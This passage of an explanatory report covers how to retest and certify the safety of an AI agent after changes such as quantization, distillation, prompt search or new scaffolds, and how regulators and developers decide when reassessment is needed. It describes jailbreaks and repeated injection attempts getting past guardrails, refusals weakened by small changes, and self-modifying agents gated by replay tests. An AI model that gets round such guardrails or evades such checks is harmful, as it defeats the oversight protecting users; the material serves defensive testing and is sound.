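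Any change that can affect behavior should trigger a run of the test suite. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) includes changes to the model, prompts, sampling settings, tools, filters and surrounding code. Changes to serving settings should also trigger a run, since Xu and colleagues found that changing only the cache format eliminated some refusals. Zhou adds changes outside the developer's own code, such as a provider's new model version or an updated document collection. The retailer may not hear about these, so it should also run the suite on a schedule.

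Some regression tests don't need a model. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns scripted replies, and check the recorded trace of what the agent did. To test the refund rule, the retailer can script a call to the payment tool for $900 and require that the trace shows a pause and no payment. The test takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it can run after every code edit. It doesn't measure how often the real model would attempt such a payment.

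### How many times to run each case

Bhardwaj's tests can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive". Suppose an agent must handle a case acceptably at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive because the true rate could be above or below 85%. If it succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, and the agent passes. When a release depends on the test, an inconclusive result should lead to more runs before the release goes ahead.

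A sequential test can stop early when the evidence is clear. To distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, the software keeps a running score. Each success lowers it by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69. The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89, so 20 successes in a row are enough to pass and five failures in a row are enough to fail. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The average length is about 54 runs at either rate, roughly half that of a test with a fixed number of runs. (Bhardwaj gives 34 runs for an agent at 80%, which does not follow from his formula.)

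In his experiments, the sequential test took 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents succeeded in every run, so there was no regression to catch, and the result shows only how quickly the test passes a healthy agent. Safety limits are also stricter. With the same error rates, distinguishing a 99% success rate from 98% takes at least 222 runs, even if every run succeeds.

Bhardwaj also reports a 100% saving from analyzing recorded runs instead of new ones. Recordings of the old agent cannot show how a changed one behaves, and he acknowledges that testing a new version always requires some live runs.

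### Which cases to run first

When a full run is too expensive, the retailer has to choose which cases to run. Muse and colleagues consider a single failure too weak a signal and an overall average too coarse, so they divide the suite into groups of similar cases. In one of their experiments, for example, a coding agent solved 62.4% of 500 software problems after a prompt change, up from 37.8%, but it solved fewer than before in 12 of the 60 groups.

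CASPER uses the old version's logs to group cases in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly had the same outcome. It then runs a few cases from each group on the new version, estimates which groups now have worse results, and ranks the groups for full testing.

Muse and colleagues report that this ranking beats a random order, but the advantage seems modest. They measure the share of worsened groups found as testing proceeds, on which a random order should score about 0.5 and a perfect one about 0.75. The best variants of CASPER scored 0.60 to 0.61 after trying four cases per group, which required running 208 to 240 of the 500 cases before the ranking began. With one case per group, they scored 0.48 to 0.56.

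The experiments covered coding rather than safety. For a suite of a few hundred harmful requests, the retailer would do better to group them by type of harm and always run the most serious groups in full.

### Keeping an update only if protected cases still pass

An agent that revises its own instructions needs such a check while it is in use. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let an agent write new rules for itself after a failure, but software outside its control decides which rules to keep. The software replays up to three similar failures and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions with at least one good score. It keeps a rule if two conditions hold:

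- The target score rises by at least 0.05 on at least one of the failures.
- No score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

In 16 trial runs, 420 rules passed replay and 383 were rejected. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed their target failure but made a protected case worse. So about a third of the rules that fixed their target also caused harm elsewhere, and a gate that checked only the target would have accepted all 211.

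Some of those 211 may be noise, since Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat the replays to check whether the verdicts were stable. Two protected cases will also miss a lot of damage. The scores measured task performance, but the same gate could use refusals. On a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the software monitored the next three sessions instead, without protected cases, and rejected no rules. Rules that pass individually may still do harm together as they accumulate, which a test of one change cannot show.

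### Failures that nobody has listed

A suite can detect only the kinds of failure that its cases provoke. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also sent their 472 requests to Qwen1.5-MoE without the jailbreak, and 7.6% of the answers were harmful, both with all the experts and with fewer. Using fewer experts would therefore have passed a suite of plain requests, even though it raised the share of harmful answers by 18 points under the jailbreak.

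The retailer can reduce this risk by adding recent customer conversations and newly published jailbreaks. It can also check the suite by deliberately damaging the agent, which software engineers call mutation testing. If the retailer deletes the sentence about other customers' accounts and every test still passes, the suite needs more account cases. Bhardwaj extends this idea to tools, models and memory, but concedes that nobody has shown at scale that a suite that catches planted faults also catches complicated real ones. A structural rule is still better protection against a hazard that nobody has imagined.

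### Judges that make mistakes

Paired tests are sensitive to judge errors. On 1,000 prompts, a judge that mislabels 2% of answers at random will produce about 20 false repairs and 20 false new failures.

A classifier's errors can also favor one direction. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had two people label 587 answers without knowing which version had written them. By their labels, clearly harmful answers rose by 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE, compared with 18.4 by the classifier's. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite the rise was 2.5 points instead of 6.6, small enough to be due to chance. Much of the difference came from partial answers, which the classifier usually counted as harmful.

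For these two models, people read both answers to every prompt on which the classifier's verdict had changed, a method worth copying. In the retailer's example, that would mean reading 80 answers instead of 2,000. This exposes false flips but not real changes that the classifier missed, so people should also read a random sample of answers to prompts whose verdict didn't change.

The judge may also change. In Tayebati and colleagues' early tests, 14% of the judges' sampled explanations blamed the agent for harmless calls to the oversight software's own tools. New instructions for the judges cut this to 0.17%. Comparing scores from before and after that edit would have credited the agent with an improvement that came from the new instructions. The retailer should save the old agent's answers and regrade them with the new ones whenever the judge changes.

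### A suite that becomes part of the objective

The most serious objection applies to automated search. A suite that the search uses at every step is no longer an independent test. Unsafe candidates can pass by luck, not only under a limit on the average but even under a strict pointwise rule that allows no negative flips. Suppose the suite contains 188 requests that the original agent handled safely, and every candidate would break 2% of requests of that kind. Each candidate then has a 0.98¹⁸⁸ ≈ 2.2% chance of passing all 188 without a negative flip, so about 22 of 1,000 candidates would pass.

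That effect comes from lucky selection alone. If the search also uses the failed cases to write new instructions, as GEPA and CAPO do, the instructions can fit those particular requests and do little for similar ones.

*SafeStart* includes a mild example of a repair that worked less well on new cases. The repair runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight words or word pieces of the answer. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it removed about 90% of the increase in harmful answers on the original requests, but only 56% on 889 new requests not used in its design. It held up well on the other two models.

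Testing the finalist on new requests helps only if those requests haven't influenced the search. Someone who isn't running the search should therefore keep them in a sealed suite, separate from the search's development suite, run it once on the finalist, and report only a pass or a fail. If the finalist fails and the search resumes, the sealed suite has influenced the search, and the retailer needs new cases. A statistical method called the reusable holdout can allow one set of cases to be reused more times.

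### What a run costs for each kind of step

Suppose the retailer runs its 400 requests five times each, or 2,000 runs per version. The numbers of versions below are illustrative:

| Step | Versions | Runs if every version gets the full suite | A typical run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 3 formats | 6,000 | One answer |
| Distillation | 1 student | 2,000 | One answer, plus some agent scenarios |
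| Prompt compilation | 50 prompts | 100,000 | A conversation with tool calls |
| Scaffold tuning | 20 scaffolds | 40,000 | A whole task with many model calls |

For the first two steps, running the suite takes too little time and computing power to justify skipping it. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues generated and judged 1,416 answers in minutes on one graphics processor.

The other two steps differ because they produce many candidates and each run takes longer. At Bhardwaj's example price of 15 cents a run for a support agent, 100,000 runs cost $15,000. He estimates $5 to $15 a run for complex agents, so 40,000 runs would cost at least $200,000. Running the full suite only on the finalist takes 2,000 runs, which cost $300 at 15 cents each or $10,000 at $5 each. During the search, the retailer can run the mock tests after every code edit and a small development suite in every round.

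## Certificates: bounding the risk of the changed system

If the finalist carries out 12 of the 200 harmful requests in the sealed suite, its measured rate is 6%, exactly the retailer's limit. But its true rate over all the harmful requests it will ever receive could be 8%, if the sample was slightly lucky. A certificate is a statement that a risk is below a limit, backed by a proof or by a statistical bound with a stated error probability. The retailer can already get a statistical certificate for its agent. Proofs about learned behavior also exist, but mostly for small image classifiers.

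### From a test result to a bound

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If an agent mishandles a share p of requests, and the n test requests are independent draws from the same source as the real ones, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing them all. Setting this chance equal to a small error probability δ and solving for p gives an upper bound:

U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

An agent with a true failure rate above U would have less than a δ chance of a perfect score. For 200 requests and δ = 10%, U is 1.1%.

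For k failures, statisticians use the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the rate U at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(n, j) · Uʲ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. For 12 failures in 200 cases, U is 8.8%, so the finalist can be certified at 8.8% but not at 6%. Certification at 6% would require at most 7 failures in the 200 cases.

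The error probability limits how often the test passes an agent that is over the limit. If the retailer tested 100 such agents, it would expect at most about 10 to pass. This does not mean that a certified agent has a 90% chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested agents were over it. The bound also covers only an average over a particular source of requests. *Lumos* (2025) therefore states the distribution in its requirements, for example by requiring a probability of at least 0.99 that the response to a prompt from that distribution is safe.

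Certifying that a harm is rare takes many test cases. With no failures and a 5% error probability, certifying a rate below 1% takes 299 cases, and certifying a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the rate itself.

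A test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones is a better remedy than a longer test. Suppose a skilled attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list of prompts that each expose the harm once in 1,000 tries would need about 4,400 clean results to match this. These rates are illustrative, and a real campaign would need its own measurements.

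### The price of choosing among candidates

A bound for one agent is no longer valid for the best of several, because the winner may owe its score to luck. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability by the number of candidates. If each of N bounds is wrong with a probability of at most δ/N, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most N · δ/N = δ. The retailer can then pick any candidate whose bound is below the limit. The total error probability in this table is 10%:

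| Candidates | Error probability for each | Cases without a failure needed to certify 10% | Failures allowed in 200 cases to certify 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.5% | 51 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 88 | 1 |

The number of cases in the second column of results grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of N. The last column shows that the correction can also reject agents whose risk is well below the limit. Among 20 candidates, an agent with a true risk of 3%, half the limit, has only about a 15% chance of passing a 200-case test. Using a larger suite or sending only the two or three most promising candidates to certification would fix this.

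A similar count works when an optimizer changes weights instead of choosing from a list. A change that takes b bits to write down is one of at most 2ᵇ possible changes. At 1,000 bits, certifying a 10% limit on the failure rate would take about 6,600 cases without a failure. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses more refined bounds of this kind for language models fine-tuned to judge safety. Very compact forms of fine-tuning got useful guarantees from as few as 792 examples, while standard LoRA got none even with about 300,000.

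Quantization can shorten a model's description, because many sets of weights behave identically after rounding. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses this to tighten a bound on prediction error by 2% to 5%. The paper's model had only 9,472 weights, and the bound doesn't concern refusals.

### Certifying after the search: CPS

*Learn then Test* (2021) turned these ideas into a general method. For each candidate, the developer tests the hypothesis that its risk is over the limit, corrects for the number of tests, and keeps the candidates for which that hypothesis is rejected. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), such control works regardless of the quality of the model or the distribution of the data. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used the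 method to select prompts, with bounds that can cover the worst-off users as well as the average.

In November 2026, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues combined it with automatic prompt search in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. They optimized the system prompt of a guardrail, a language model that reads a message and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. The retailer could put one in front of its agent. The guardrail should let through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping its missed-attack rate, the share of attacks it lets through, at or below a limit α.

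Their first method, CPS (Certified Prompt Search), optimizes first and certifies afterward:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA on each, which gives 20 prompts.
2. Test every prompt on separate certification data and compute its Clopper-Pearson bound, with a 10% error probability divided by 20.
3. Keep the prompts whose bounds are at or below α.
4. Return the one that lets through the most harmless messages, or nothing if no prompt qualifies.

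The less certification data there is, the further below the limit a prompt's measured miss rate has to be. Jawad and colleagues had 903 attacks from BIPIA, a collection of instructions hidden in ordinary documents, and 149 from Deepset, a smaller set of direct attacks. To be certified at a 10% limit, a prompt could miss at most 67 of the BIPIA attacks (7.4%) but only 5 of the Deepset attacks (3.4%).

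### Certifying during the search: CRISP

If none of the 20 prompts is good enough, CPS has to stop. The second method, CRISP, feeds the certification results back into the search. In each round it takes the certified prompt that lets through the most harmless training messages and rewrites it to let through more. It also takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks and rewrites it to miss fewer.

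This creates the problem of a suite that becomes part of the objective. New prompts now depend on the certification data, so the ordinary Bonferroni correction fails. CRISP uses a reusable holdout, a test set that the search can consult repeatedly because it learns very little each time. The procedure, called Guess-and-Check, handles each new prompt as follows:

1. Compute a bound from the training data. If it is above α, reject the prompt without consulting the certification data.
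2. Otherwise, compute a bound from the certification data. If the training bound is the higher of the two, report the training bound. The search then learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, report the missed-attack rate on the certification data, rounded to a coarse grid, plus a safety margin. Stop the search if no valid margin is left.

The proof relies on each check having a limited number of possible reports. With the training data and the rewriting model's random choices fixed, one could in principle list every prompt the search might write after every possible sequence of reports. The certification data only determine which path the search takes through this list. Jawad and colleagues divide the 10% error probability among all the paths, which amounts to a Bonferroni correction over every prompt the search could have submitted.

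Later checks get smaller shares of the allowed error probability. After ten successful checks, the next one is allowed about 0.03%, and certifying a 10% limit takes 77 attacks without a miss instead of 22. The training data have to meet the same standard. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, so at a 10% limit even a perfect prompt cannot get past the first step once the search has used four checks.

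### What CPS and CRISP achieved

Jawad and colleagues tested two OpenAI models as guardrails, on both sets of attacks, with limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. CPS certified a prompt in eight of these twelve settings, and CRISP in all twelve. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on separate test data. The table gives the missed-attack rates on those data.

| Guardrail model | Attacks | Unoptimized prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | CPS, 20% limit | CRISP, 20% limit |
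|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | BIPIA | 60% | 37% | 33% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Deepset | 29% | 29% | 16% | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | BIPIA | 38% | 21% | 40% | None certified | 14% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Deepset | 35% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 5% |

Ordinary prompt optimization mostly made these guardrails safer. In eight comparisons with the unoptimized prompt, GEPA and MIPROv2 lowered the missed-attack rate six times, left it unchanged once, and raised it once, from 38% to 40%. Both optimizers maximized accuracy on a mixture of attacks and harmless messages, so catching attacks was a large part of the metric. This fits the finding that the same optimizers make answers more dangerous when the metric rewards harm. But without a limit on missed attacks, a GEPA prompt still missed 40% of them, even though the metric rewarded catching them.

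The CPS result is missing from the table because GEPA wrote no prompt that qualified for the 20% limit. There was enough data, since with 903 certification attacks a prompt could have missed about 16% of them and still qualified. CRISP was designed for cases where no prompt qualifies. Where both methods succeeded, however, CPS let through at least as many harmless messages as CRISP in seven of eight settings. With GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA at the 10% limit, CPS let through 84% and CRISP only 58%. The retailer would therefore do well to try CPS first and use CRISP if nothing qualifies.

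A 10% error probability means that the bounds may occasionally fail, and a single split of the data can hardly test this. Jawad and colleagues therefore split BIPIA 50 times and reran CRISP on each split, with limits of 20% and 30% on the missed-attack rate. CRISP certified a prompt in 99 of the 100 runs, and no certified prompt exceeded its limit on the test data. The splits share many examples, so this is weaker evidence than 50 new data sets would be. The missed-attack rate averaged 9% under the 20% limit and 15% under the 30% limit, which suggests that the method is quite conservative and blocks some harmless messages unnecessarily.

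### Outside the guarantee

The certificate assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as the certification data. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how badly a limit can fail when this assumption is false. In that study, a model answers only if its stated confidence is above a threshold chosen to keep the error rate below 20%. Thresholds chosen on one set of questions gave error rates of 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50% for Llama-3.1-8B on another set. If fraudsters change their methods, the retailer needs new test cases and a new certificate.

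The certificate does not cover repeated attempts by a persistent attacker. If every variant of an attack had an independent 6% chance of getting past the guardrail, an attacker who tried 40 variants would succeed 92% of the time, even though the guardrail met its limit on single messages. Jawad and colleagues tried up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks against GPT-4o-mini. With MIPROv2's prompt, 80% of the attacks had got through by the 40th try. With CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit, no more than 7% got through in 100 tries. That is encouraging, but at this limit CRISP's prompt for the same model also blocked 42% of harmless messages.

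Their guardrail also gives a single yes-or-no verdict and always outputs its most probable word. An agent that samples its answers and acts over many turns is harder to certify. The retailer can still apply the same bound if it draws requests independently, runs each one once and grades the outcomes correctly. Running 200 requests five times each does not provide 1,000 independent cases. If the retailer also wants to bound over-refusal and each type of harm, it has to divide the error probability among the bounds.

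When no candidate qualifies, the agent can hand some requests to people. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum for the share it must hand over. If the true risk μ is above the limit α, any valid method must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers. An agent with a 12% risk and a 6% limit would have to hand over at least 6.4% of harmful requests, and 6.4% would be enough only if it could identify its own failures perfectly.

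### Proofs that carry over to a changed network

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof about every input in a region. The simplest way to carry such a proof from one network to another uses margins, the gaps between output scores. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks, no margin differs by more than 2τ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this fact to extend a proof about a pruned network, one with some weights removed, to the original.

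In the earlier example, where rounding turned a refusal into compliance, the refusal led by 0.2 and each score moved by 0.15. Since 2τ = 0.3 is larger than the lead, no proof was possible. The answer about opening hours led by 3, so it was safe. But a useful certificate would need a τ that is valid for every request in the region, and measuring a few requests can't establish that.

Verifiers usually compute a range of possible values for each neuron. Suppose one input lies between 0 and 0.1, another lies between 0.3 and 0.4, and a neuron multiplies their sum by 5. Its value then lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer, and if the correct class has the highest score for all values in the final ranges, it has proved the property. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the verifier can fail to prove a property that holds.

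*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) reuses part of this work after quantization or pruning. Its tool, FANC, stores templates, which are regions of intermediate values from which the remaining layers provably give the right answer. For the changed network, FANC adjusts each template and checks that it is still valid. It then computes the new ranges of intermediate values only up to the template's layer. If they fit inside the template, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers. This produces a new proof for the changed network faster than starting from scratch, without assuming that the old proof still holds.

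The tests of FANC used image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons. One task was to prove that no change to any 2 × 2 patch of pixels could alter the classification of an image, which takes 729 separate proofs for one handwritten digit. On quantized networks, FANC was up to 4.1 times faster than verifying from scratch, with a median of 1.55 times. It gave little or no speedup for one 8-bit network that differed a lot from the original. All the networks had been trained for robustness, because verification mostly fails on networks trained the ordinary way, even before they are changed.

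The newest study of the idea, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026), reports smaller gains. Reusing templates at fixed layers slowed verification by up to 14% when few ranges fit inside the templates. The study's tool, which predicts where templates will help, was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed method. The largest network tested had 8,448 neurons.

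### Carrying over a statistical certificate

Randomized smoothing works on larger networks because it needs only samples. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on a single image.

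*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) extends this certificate to a quantized network. The method estimates an upper bound ζ on how often the original and quantized networks disagree on noisy copies of the image, and replaces p with p − ζ. With σ = 1, p = 80% and ζ = 1%, the radius shrinks only from 0.84 to 0.81. The method saves time because disagreement is rare after 8-bit quantization, and estimating a rate near zero takes fewer samples than estimating one near 50%. For 500 images, it cut certification from 2.9 hours to 0.7 on a 110-layer network. On ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, it cut the time from 27.8 hours to 22.5. Heavier pruning caused more disagreement, and reusing the original certificate was then sometimes slower than certifying from scratch.

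The retailer could use the same subtraction for refusals, without any noise. Every request that the new agent mishandles is either one that the old agent mishandled too or a negative flip, so

R(f′) ≤ R(f) + (probability of a negative flip)

Suppose the old agent failed on 600 of 10,000 requests, which bounds its risk at 6.4% with a 5% error probability. The retailer runs both agents on 200 new requests and finds no negative flips, which bounds the flip probability at 1.5%, also with a 5% error probability. The new agent's risk is then at most 7.9%, with a total error probability of 10%. Testing the new agent alone on 200 requests, with 12 failures, gave a bound of 8.8%. Just three flips would remove this advantage by raising the combined bound to about 10%.

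### Why proofs do not yet reach refusals

Size is the most obvious obstacle, since language models have billions of weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) splits verification across devices, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certificates to language models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. Those certificates cover how individual attention heads behave near given inputs, which is far from proving that a model refuses to help with fraud.

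Verification requires a definition of what to prove, which more computing power would not supply. For images, it makes sense to verify a small region around each one, because a digit remains the same digit when a few pixels change slightly. Similar wording is a poor guide for prompts, because changing one word can turn an honest complaint into a fraudulent one, while a complete paraphrase may leave a fraudulent request just as harmful. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with access only to inputs and outputs may have to try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. Verification is practical only for sets of prompts with a compact formal description, and nobody has one for requests to commit fraud.

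Even one prompt has too many possible answers to check them all. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. They steer the search toward harmful answers, then add up the exact probabilities that the unmodified model assigns to the ones they find. If the retailer found three different fraudulent letters with probabilities of 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.1%, its agent would comply with that request at least 0.8% of the time. Unlike a sampled estimate, this figure has no statistical error, though it depends on correctly judging the letters as harmful. The method can prove that an agent exceeds a risk limit on a particular request, but finding no harmful answers would not prove that the agent is safe.

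## When developers and regulators require a changed system to be assessed again

A certificate applies to one version of a system. When the retailer rounds its model again or installs a new scaffold, somebody has to decide whether the old certificate still counts and which tests to repeat. Re-certification means assessing the changed system again before releasing it. Regulators and AI companies have written rules for when this is required, most of them based on an increase in the model's abilities or the computing power used to change it. A change that uses little computing power and weakens refusals without adding new abilities can avoid re-certification under nearly all of these rules.

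### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission uses computing power as a proxy, and presumes a significant change if the modification takes more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

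A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier that cannot estimate this should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

If the retailer's small model was trained on 3 trillion tokens, training it on another trillion would reach the threshold. Budathoki and colleagues used 11,435 distillation examples, or about 3.4 million tokens if each has 300. One pass over that data takes roughly 1/300,000 of the threshold compute, yet one of their runs more than tripled Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench. Quantization usually takes less compute than one such pass, and a new system prompt or scaffold requires no training.

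The threshold is meant to determine who counts as a provider, not to detect whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will cross it only in exceptional cases. The duties of those who do cross it cover only the modification. For most models, these duties concern documentation and copyright rather than safety tests.

The threshold also doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything the provider later builds on the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never a new model. The advantage is that a provider with duties to manage systemic risk keeps them through every later update, but it then needs some other rule for deciding when an update calls for new tests.

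### Relying on an earlier assessment

That rule is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers of models with systemic risk can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, let a provider skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is normally a model that has already been through the full assessment. For each systemic risk, the new model has to meet these conditions:

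- The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- Its scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains the clause using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, listed from largest to smallest. If the largest has passed a full assessment, a smaller, less capable model may not need its own.

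A quantized copy will nearly always meet the benchmark condition, since rounding rarely makes a model more capable. The safeguards condition ought to exclude a copy that has lost its refusals, but it depends on what the provider knows, and a provider that has not rerun its refusal tests on the copy will not know of any difference. The clause would be much safer if it required providers to rerun those tests.

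OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company applies the Code. OpenAI updates a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples are further post-training that materially changes capabilities, riskier uses or integrations within OpenAI's systems, and serious incidents. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, releasing an updated model may trigger "light-touch" evaluations.

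### What developers treat as a new model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a separate company policy for the most severe risks. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The policy covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks at that threshold. OpenAI's examples include new frontier models, the release of a model's weights, significant new features, and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

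One footnote covers versions that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model it has determined is below the High threshold. These versions will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains that Google DeepMind believes could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, the company compares versions after a post-training run, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It treats versions as the same model if they get their basic capabilities mainly from the same foundational training run. A student model with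 its own pre-training could therefore count as a new model, while a quantized copy would not.

Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and includes evaluations of capabilities and alignment. Anthropic may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed. The 2024 version of the policy had a numerical trigger that the current version lacks: a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

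The table applies these rules to the retailer's four kinds of change. None of the documents names all four, so several entries are inferences from their wording.

| Rule | Quantized copy | Distilled student | New system prompt | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for modifiers | Far below the threshold | Usually far below it | No training compute | No training compute |
| Code of Practice | Can rely on the earlier assessment if similarly safe | Same | New assessment only if it undermines the earlier one | Same, and more likely if it adds tools |
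| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ordinarily exempt if the original was below High | Same, unless unexpectedly capable | Not mentioned | Covered if it adds significant features or abilities |
| Google DeepMind | Covered if capabilities rise materially | Same, or a full assessment as a new model | Not mentioned | Partly anticipated in the original tests |
| Anthropic | Next periodic report | Next report, or sooner if much more capable | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |

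These policies bind only the companies that wrote them, and only for very severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a customer-service agent that starts writing false damage claims is far below that level, so the retailer has to write its own rule for when to reassess the agent.

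### When a capability trigger is enough

Exempting a compressed copy of a weak model from reassessment is reasonable. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, together with the best scaffolds available. If that version cannot help someone build a biological weapon, a quantized copy that has lost all its refusals almost certainly can't either, because the earlier result did not depend on refusals.

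The same approach partly covers future scaffolds. Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the kinds of scaffolding others are likely to build, and sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level. OpenAI treats any single capability measurement as a lower bound, since better scaffolds may reveal more.

This reasoning fails once a model is over the threshold, because the model's safety then depends on safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The footnote's exemption therefore does not apply to compressed copies of Astra. But under the framework, OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse safeguards it has already tested, and one argument it accepts is that a model refuses harmful tasks and resists jailbreaks. Even a pipeline step as small as a new cache format can change that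 behavior.

Evidence about safeguards outside the model is more likely to remain valid after the model changes. A monitor that scans conversations still works after someone rounds the model's weights, although the developer should check that it still detects the new version's harmful answers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. OpenAI was also revising its Preparedness Framework at the time.

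A capability test is of almost no use to the retailer because even a small model can write a false damage claim. The model's refusal is the main protection, so the retailer has to retest refusals after every step that can affect them. It can keep its earlier results for the refund limit as long as the payment service enforces the limit and nobody has changed that service.

### What companies disclose about smaller models

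Companies usually treat a smaller model sold under its own name as a separate product in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's October 2025 card for Claude Haiku 4.5 reported separate safety and alignment tests. Anthropic released the model under a lower safety standard than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Haiku was less capable. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 focused on the two main models and put results for the smaller versions in an appendix.

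A compressed copy served under the original's name is harder for outsiders to assess because they may not know it exists. Reflection AI's report on Beam sets a useful precedent by giving refusal rates for the 16-bit, FP8 and NVFP4 versions side by side. None of the re-evaluation triggers above specifically requires such a comparison.

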